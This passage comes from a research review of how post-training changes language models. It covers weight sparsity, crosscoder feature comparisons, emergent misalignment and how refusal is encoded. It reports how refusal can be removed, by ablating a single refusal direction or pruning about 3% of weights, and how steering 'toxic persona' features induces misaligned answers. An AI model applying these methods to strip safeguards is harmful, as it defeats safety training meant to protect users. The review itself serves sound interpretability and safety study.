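Much of the apparent sparsity comes from the number format. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, but a typical step of reinforcement learning changes a weight by about 0.000003.

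At each step, about 99% of the weights in the experiments received a nonzero gradient, the signal used to adjust a weight, but about 99% had the same rounded value afterward. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small changes can accumulate. A weight of 0.02 would need roughly 26 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed.

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on how small a difference researchers ignore. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. By that standard, 81% of the weights in one math model were unchanged, but the figure drops to 52% with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance proportional to each weight's size and examined more recent models. It found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to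 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but more than the earlier figures suggested.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the effect of rounding directly by repeating their training in a 32-bit format. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by using larger training steps. The share of unchanged weights therefore depends heavily on numerical settings that need not affect what the model learns.

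### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also tends to change particular regions of each matrix. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

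To describe these regions, they split each weight matrix into rank-one parts, ordered by strength, and identified the "principal weights" that contribute most to the strongest parts. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict, whereas supervised fine-tuning tended to change them. Reinforcement learning also barely rotated the strongest directions or changed their strength, while supervised fine-tuning did both much more. The pattern for reinforcement learning also appeared in models trained to use tools and in two models given preference training for following instructions.

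In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines which weights change. But rotating a matrix also changes which weights are small, and changes to small weights are the ones that survive rounding, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The small rotation of the strongest directions is better evidence because it doesn't depend on counting changed weights, though a smaller update would also tend to rotate them less.

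Reinforcement learning can succeed even when it is restricted to the strongest directions, as it was when Morris and colleagues trained their 13 numbers. The tendency to use other directions that Zhu and colleagues describe applies when training has no such restriction.

Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two models trained with reinforcement learning and found that their updates were nearly perpendicular at every layer. For example, if one run changes a pair of weights by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1), both runs change the same weights, but their updates are perpendicular. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that most changes occur in the middle layers, which conflicts with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that changes are spread evenly across layers.

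### How much activations change

Weights affect a model's behavior through the activations they produce. The table covers two of Chopra's experiments on Gemma 3 1B, described earlier. It compares activations at three of the model's 26 layers before and after training on 2,000 examples. "Raw" is the cosine similarity of the activations themselves, and "SAE" is the cosine similarity of the sparse autoencoder's descriptions of them.

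| Training data | Measure | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Raw | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Refusals | SAE | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Logical inference | Raw | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Logical inference | SAE | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

Even the raw figures reflect larger changes than they seem to. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of s, the difference between them is √(2 − 2s) times as long as either one. A similarity of 0.980 therefore means a change about 20% as long as the activation, and 0.960 means about 28%.

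Most of the change happened early in training. After 400 refusal examples, the SAE similarity at layer 22 had fallen to 0.762, and the next 1,600 examples lowered it only to 0.707. The number of dimensions involved depended on the layer. In Chopra's analysis of how refusal training changed the activations, the leading direction explained 89% of the variance in those changes at layer 7 but only 20% at layer 22.

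Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike training on the other tasks, mainly affects early layers. The evidence is a count of autoencoder features that switched on or off when Chopra shifted the original activations along the most disruptive directions of change. For refusal training, the count was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method appears to select ten features for each direction, so these counts reflect only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite conclusion, since they fell most at layer 22 for refusal training too.

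The model was small and had already received instruction tuning, which probably included some training on refusals. The figures for refusal training therefore measure the effect of further examples, and the original safety training may have changed the model's activations more. The figures also don't show whether training created new features or changed how the model uses existing ones, which takes other methods to determine.

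### Why later layers change more

Fine-tuning generally changes activations more in layers nearer the output. Billa fine-tuned 15 models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, and compared their activations at seven depths. This pattern appeared in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs.

This could be a side effect of training, because the error signal travels backward from the output and later layers often receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1% of their size. The table shows how steeply activation change increased with depth in four small models that continued training on text prediction. A slope of zero means no overall increase.

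| Model | Ordinary updates | Equalized updates |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |

Unequal updates can account for the whole slope in Pythia-160M and part of it in CodeGen, but not for the slopes in OPT and GPT-2, which became steeper when updates were equalized. In larger models, the slope with equalized updates was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, well below that of the smaller OPT model, and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, compared with none in Pythia-160M. The pattern is therefore partly an artifact of gradient flow, to a degree that varies with the model's design and size.

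Even with equalized updates, small changes in each layer can add up, because an activation near the output has passed through all the earlier layers. This is another possible cause, and it could also explain how weight changes spread evenly through a network might produce the largest activation changes near its output. Billa didn't test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the experiments don't show how much of the pattern in post-trained assistants has the same causes.

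### Does a small update mean a weak representation?

A small update can produce a strongly encoded feature. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix, which passes every activation on unchanged, and let u be a direction of length 1. If training replaces the identity matrix I with

I + 2uuᵀ

then the component along u becomes three times as large and its variance nine times as large. The size of the identity matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 64, and the size of the update is 2. A rank-one change of about 3% is therefore enough to make a minor feature a dominant one.

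A large weight change can also have no effect. Zhu and colleagues rotated a model's weights, which changed many individual values but left the output the same. Sparsity is a poor measure of strength too, because Shenfeld and colleagues got the same performance whether their number format made the updates sparse or dense.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how well the size of an update predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and two measures of activation change explained 52% and 55%. The best predictor was KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's output probabilities on the new task moved from their original values. It explained 96% of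 the variation in this network and 71% in language models. The experiment doesn't measure how durable the new behavior is, but it shows that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor even of how much the model forgets.

An equally small change can reverse a small update, as in the earlier refusal example, but small changes can also remove features learned in pretraining. In the identity-matrix example, subtracting uuᵀ changes the matrix by only 1.6%, yet it erases whatever the network encoded along u, however strong it was. To show that late behaviors are easier to remove, researchers would have to compare the smallest change that removes a late behavior with the smallest change that removes a pretrained feature, and further training might not produce either change.

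## Does post-training add features or redirect old ones?

Post-training mostly changes how a model uses features it already has. Fine-tuned models often keep abilities they no longer show, and base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, already refuse many harmful requests. Direct comparisons of base and chat models find few features unique to the chat model. But some features for conversation and refusal seem to be new, and post-training can also add knowledge and skill.

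### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they would know which abilities each model had before fine-tuning. They counted a model as having an ability if a linear readout from some layer gave the right output for every input in a specified range, even if the model's final answer was wrong.

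In the main experiment, a grammar generated strings of letters, and two tokens in front of each string specified the task, such as counting the a's. Pretraining covered several counting and indexing tasks, while fine-tuning covered only counting b's. The researchers varied the share of pretraining counting examples that involved b from 0.1% to 30%. They also added a shortcut to some of the fine-tuning data by making each string contain exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's only had to add one.

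Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining tended to use the shortcut, so they did well on new strings that followed the pattern and badly on strings that didn't. Models with more practice at counting b learned to count it properly, even when most of the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small transformation g on top of an existing ability f, so the model computes g(f(x)). In the shortcut, f counts the a's and g adds one.

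To locate the wrapper, they searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the model's ability to count a's. In models fine-tuned with small updates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the one learned in fine-tuning. A linear probe could usually still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's layers about as well as from the pretrained model's. The main exception was a model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining and then received larger fine-tuning updates.

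The researchers also retrained the models to count *a*. If *b* had been common in pretraining, the models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. If *b* had been rare, they took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count *b* but not *a* needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger updates. Recovery was therefore much faster than learning from scratch when the old and new tasks shared a well-practiced ability, but only modestly faster in the models that relied on the shortcut.

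Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison uses the fine-tuning method that left twists in 12% of stories, the same share as in a control model pretrained without any twists.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
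|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, larger updates | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, smaller updates | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned them faster. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests small samples, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

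### Preference training can bypass an old ability

Training can hide an old ability with a wrapper in a few neurons, or with tiny changes spread over the whole network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found changes of the second kind in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response.

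The researchers fitted a linear probe that separated toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. These vectors made insults and obscenities more probable. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, on about 6,000 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, and the score fell to 0.208.

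This training left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the vectors that promote toxic words were still present. The neurons responded less because training had shifted the residual stream out of the region that activates them.

This shift came from small changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 outputs a slightly negative number instead of zero, so it still subtracts a little of its vector from the stream. Suppose 1,000 inactive neurons each output −0.05, and training moves each one's vector by 0.01 against some direction. Because the outputs are negative, each change pushes the stream 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 along that direction, and all 1,000 together push it 0.5.

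After DPO, editing seven neurons raised the toxicity score back to 0.458, slightly above its original value. The model's ability to produce toxic text was intact, and DPO had only stopped ordinary prompts from activating it.

Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the change was so widely spread because DPO penalizes departures from the original model's output probabilities. The fine-tuning that produced local wrappers had no such penalty. Both studies also concern abilities that training covers or suppresses. Old features are most likely to survive in these cases, because training rewards the model only for not using them.

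### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader claim that also covers new behaviors. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users."

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Human raters compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Only 13 training examples involved harmful requests,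 yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

A small dataset can thus turn a base model into a competent assistant, but this doesn't show that more data would add only style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and tested them on tasks with objectively correct answers. Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, much as it does in pretraining, so it kept improving well beyond the first few. Suitable post-training also made models much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that need several steps of reasoning. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification."

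The superficial alignment hypothesis may fit safety better than reasoning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* describes one way to define superficial knowledge, as whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its output layer. Using this definition, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found such knowledge sufficient for safety and for removing toxic language, but not for matching the aligned model on math problems or on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. If retraining the output layer is enough to make a model safe, the base model's last hidden layer must already encode the features that safe replies depend on.

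*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and proposes a more general definition. It measures the complexity of a task T by the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score δ when it has access to the model's weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that no short program can solve on its own can be solved by a short program with access to a pretrained model. On the math test GSM8K, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

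Post-training shortened the programs further. After pretraining, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best math score and 25 million to reach its best score on following instructions. After post-training, adding bits beyond about 10,000 made little difference to either score. Some of this reduction may reflect direct practice, because the post-training data included training examples for both tests. All the lengths are upper bounds, since no method can guarantee finding the shortest program.

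Post-training raised the math score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make old performance easier to reach. A model can make such a gain without new features by learning to combine old ones. Lin (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, trained GPT-2 on a decision task from neuroscience that was new to it. The fine-tuned model depended heavily on its pretrained representations, especially in later layers, while a copy trained on the task from scratch developed more specialized mechanisms.

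### Base models already refuse

Refusal is a good test of these ideas because it seems to come from safety training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined a direction that controls refusal in chat models and found similar activity along it in their base models. It concluded that safety training connects an existing representation to refusal instead of creating a new one.

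That study assumed that base models don't refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, while adding it raised the refusal rate to over 88%. These two models therefore had the feature and a working link from it to refusal before chat training, and chat training made that link more reliable.

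But the "base" models may have had some assistant training already. Companies filter pretraining data and sometimes add instructions or text written by other models. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also contain many of its replies. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web text collected before then. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, often a statement that it could not understand or help.

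Its refusal mechanism also seemed different. Ablating a refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. It did stop Vicuna, a chat model built on it, when the direction came from Vicuna's own activations, but not when it came from the base model's. Chat training may have given this model a partly new mechanism, although Kissane and colleagues note that it was also less capable than the other two, which could explain the difference.

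In a later test reported in the discussion of their post, Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful, polite assistant, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. Base models' refusal rates thus depend heavily on the prompt. The scoring also looked for stock phrases such as "I cannot," so it could miss some refusals. The 48% is therefore a rough figure, but some tendency to refuse clearly exists before post-training. LIMA was built on a larger model from the LLaMA 1 family, so its 13 safety examples may have strengthened a tendency that was already there.

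### How many features are unique to the chat model?

To compare two models more broadly, researchers use a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both at once. Each entry in its dictionary, called a latent, has one strength, f, for a given input and a separate direction, d, in each model:

base activation ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

chat activation ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + …

If a latent's direction has almost no length in the base model, the feature appears to be unique to the chat model. The first crosscoders had thousands of such latents, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many were artifacts of an ℓ₁ penalty on the length of each direction. This penalty can shrink a direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature a little. It can also split one shared feature into separate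 latents for the two models.

Minder and colleagues checked each suspicious latent by measuring how well it explained the base model's activations. They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents rather than penalizing length. For each pair of models, the table gives the number of latents that seemed unique to the later model, with the number that failed the check in parentheses.

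| Models compared | ℓ₁ penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (235) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 (58) | 0 |

For Gemma, 134 latents are less than 0.2% of the dictionary's 73,728, but the number depends on the cutoff. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents were less than 20% as present in the base model as in the chat model, and 979 were less than 40%. Many features are therefore between old and new.

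This measure of presence combines how strongly a feature appears with how often. For example, a feature that the base model encodes at full strength in 30% of the relevant contexts can score the same as one that it always encodes at 30% strength. Partly for this reason, a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that the model has begun to use in new contexts. Minder and colleagues describe this as a significant limitation.

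The ℓ₁ crosscoder did show signs of old features being used in new contexts. It had 109 pairs of latents with nearly the same direction, although one latent in each pair seemed unique to the base model and the other to the chat model. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents responded mainly to different contexts. For those features, chat training seems to have changed the contexts in which the model uses a direction more than it changed the direction itself.

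The reasoning model in the last row had received extended reinforcement learning. The absence of new latents fits the earlier evidence that such training can succeed by adjusting a few parameters. But the starting model had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, so the comparison can't show what happens when a model first learns to reason.

A count of zero can also mean that the crosscoder missed something. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) points out that crosscoders, like other sparse autoencoders, can overlook small changes. Its version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. In tests on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow trait, such as a false belief or a habit of giving risky advice, this version found a feature related to the trait in all ten. None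 of the older versions did so in more than six.

### Features that do seem new

The latents that only Gemma's chat model seemed to use are easy to interpret. Some activate on requests for harmful instructions, others on stereotypes, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences. One activated more than three times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?", a distinction that is of little use in a model with no fixed character.

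These latents also affect the output. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model, added the top half to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed about 50% of the gap in output probabilities over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Adding all the crosscoder's latents closed only 59% of the gap over full replies, so the dictionary missed much of what chat training had changed.

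About 40% of the chat-only latents respond mainly to the special tokens that mark where a user's message or the model's reply begins and ends. These tokens play little role in ordinary pretraining text. Some of the new features may therefore represent old information, such as whether a request is harmful, that the chat model has learned to collect at these tokens. The analysis covered only a middle layer of each model, and other layers may contain more or fewer new features.

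### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice may start to recommend reckless investments. If the training had built a new feature specific to medicine, we would not expect the bad advice to spread to other subjects.

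*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces emergent misalignment to features that represent kinds of characters. Of the sparse autoencoder latents tested, a "toxic persona" latent was the most effective at steering the original model toward misalignment. In the pretraining data, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to talk a model out of its assistant role.

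*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters that ignore safety rules, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

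Anguita and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning, described earlier, may explain this. When training reuses old features, it favors those that are already strong. A model can fit examples of bad medical advice by learning a rule about medicine or by taking on a generally harmful character. If pretraining has made the harmful character a strong feature, slightly increasing its activity may be the easier solution, and this also changes answers on other topics.

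Kassem and colleagues' experiments support this account, but they also show why steering alone is weak evidence that a feature is old. When they added the direction behind emergent misalignment to the model from before the narrow fine-tuning, that model became misaligned too. But the same test worked for a false fact. Llama had been trained on invented documents claiming that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F. The model from before that training rejected the claim, but adding the direction made it agree.

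The original model responds to the direction even though it did not hold this belief. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the original model's later layers can respond to a direction that first came into use during fine-tuning. The persona latents are active on pretraining text, which is better evidence than this response that those features predate fine-tuning.

A third case was less clear. Kassem and colleagues studied a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. Adding the direction for this preference to the original model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but did not give it a clear preference for cats. The broad animal feature probably existed before fine-tuning, while the specific preference depended on something fine-tuning added.

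### Comparing the strength of links

If a late behavior relies on an old feature, we can learn little about how firmly the model holds the behavior by measuring the feature. In the earlier refusal example, the network refuses if the activation along u, multiplied by the link's strength g, exceeds 1. The activation is 3 for a harmful request. With g = 1, the link can lose two-thirds of its strength before refusals stop. With g = 0.4, the product is 1.2, and a 17% loss is enough to stop them. Before any loss, the network refuses every harmful request in both cases, and all five measures of the feature's own strength in that layer are identical.

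Post-training can change what activates an existing feature or what that feature causes. In GPT-2, DPO changed the computation before the toxic neurons so that ordinary prompts activated them less. In emergent misalignment, ordinary prompts activate the toxic persona more. In Qwen and Gemma, the refusal feature was already present, and chat training made the models refuse harmful requests more often. The increase from 48% to 90% measures the whole chain from request to refusal, so it doesn't show whether the request activated the feature more strongly or the feature had a stronger effect on the response.

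Steering can test how strongly a feature affects the output, by measuring how much a researcher must add to or subtract from its direction to change that output. Kassem and colleagues found that adding the misalignment direction strongly affected the original model, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment less. They suggest that the direction mainly amplifies harmful answers and is less able to suppress them. Another possibility is that fine-tuning created more than one route to the behavior, in which case measuring a single route would understate how firmly the behavior is established.

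A fair comparison would apply the same measurements to a link that pretraining formed, such as the one between recognizing French and continuing in French. The two features would need to be similarly strong, or the comparison would not separate the strength of the link from the strength of the feature.

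## Is refusal confined to a small part of the model?

In many chat models, a single direction in activation space or a few percent of the weights is enough to control refusal, and safety training changes the first few words of a reply much more than the rest. This doesn't show that refusal is confined to a small part of the model. Later work found that several directions can control refusal, that models encode harmfulness partly separately from refusal, and that the changes from safety training overlap heavily with those from other training. Researchers can also control many concepts learned in pretraining through a single direction, so that alone doesn't show that refusal is weakly represented or learned late.

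### One direction

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, the researchers computed many candidate directions by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then kept the most effective direction. Ablating this direction made the models answer most of 100 harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

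Ablation had little effect on tests of general knowledge and math, but TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Perhaps this is because many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics models often refuse to discuss.

This method takes the difference between two averages, which is always a single direction, so it can't reveal whether a model has other ways of refusing. Llama 2 seems to have at least one. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-weight version complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), but with only 4.4% when it had its default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen models. The researchers also left open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something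 with no simple name.

### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. In a two-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges b₁ and b₂, every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0

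controls refusal, so the region is a quarter of a plane. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, some directions in the cone became much less effective, though this happened more slowly in larger models.

Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. Suppose u and v are perpendicular, and a later layer adds the activation's component along u to its component along v. Removing u then weakens v as well. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of dependence in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

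They therefore searched for directions that pass a stricter test, in which ablating one direction leaves the strength of another unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each new direction tended to affect refusal less than the previous ones, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together affected refusal more than ablating the direction from the difference of averages. Changing the prompt alone could suppress one of these directions, so that direction is probably not just an artifact of the search. However, Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions toward the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

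Refusal therefore involves more than one direction, but it may still occupy a small part of the space. Five directions are less than 0.1% of the 5,120 dimensions in the largest Qwen model tested.

Refusals given for different reasons also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that those based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or limited ability. Yet steering along any of the directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The explanation may be that the refusals share a core set of sparse autoencoder latents, and each kind adds others that shape its style.

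### Recognizing harm and declining to help

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Some prompts stopped a model from refusing but left its encoding of harmfulness in place.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. Along the harmfulness direction, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 0.6% of requests.

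The evidence that this direction affects the model's judgments is weaker. Adding it reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the Llama result disappeared when the researchers repeated the test using pushes of matched size and comparing against a random direction.

Two perpendicular directions can also carry the same information. If a layer's activation is h(u + v), with u and v perpendicular and of equal length, the readings along u and v are always identical. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that the refusal and harmfulness readings rose together in this way. Measured in standard deviations among harmless requests, the refusal reading averaged 2.5 to 3.1 for requests the model answered and 6.3 to 8.3 for those it refused. The harmfulness reading separated the two groups in much the same way. A low cosine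 similarity therefore doesn't show that recognizing harm and refusing are independent in practice.

### A few percent of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions. The weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary instructions made up about 3% of the total. A similar analysis of the independent directions in each weight matrix isolated about 2.5% of those directions.

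With these parts removed, the 7-billion-weight model failed to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, up from 0%. Its average score on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Guessing would score about 38%, so a model at 50% has lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. In one case, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests with no drop in its general score of 58%. The researchers counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, which could include incoherent text.

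Refusal depends on much more than the 3% that it doesn't share with general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed only the one direction, out of 4,096, that mattered most for safety in each matrix, the general score fell to 38%, no better than guessing. Over half of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could also distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Information about harm is therefore widely available in the model, even if few weights serve only to turn it into a refusal. Freezing the safety-critical weights did not reliably preserve refusals during further training, which suggests that changes elsewhere can bypass the frozen weights.

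### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

If safety had its own subspace, developers could protect it while training the rest of the model. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. They compared each chat model with its base version to find the directions along which alignment had changed the weights most. Then they fine-tuned the chat model separately on math problems and on harmful answers, and measured how much of each update lay along those directions.

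The alignment directions contained no more of the harmful update than of the math update, and no more of either than random directions did. But the part of an update along the alignment directions had a larger effect. The table shows results for two models when the researchers kept only the part along a quarter of the directions. Harmfulness is scored from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Alignment directions only | Random directions only |
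|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, math accuracy | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Llama 2 7B, math accuracy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In Qwen, the alignment directions produced 43% of the full gain in math and 46% of the full increase in harmfulness, while random directions produced about 20% of each. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect along the alignment directions, and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

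Llama 2 fits this conclusion less well. Its alignment directions produced 40% of the math gain, compared with 30% for random directions, but 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. The comparison is rough because the math scores are rounded. Still, Wei and colleagues also isolated safety-specific weights in the Llama 2 family, and the degree of separation may vary between models.

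Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the subspaces directly. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. One would expect alignment and harmful fine-tuning to overlap most, since they push the same behavior in opposite directions. Instead, the strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and math. The activations gave a similar picture, as two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with math prompts.

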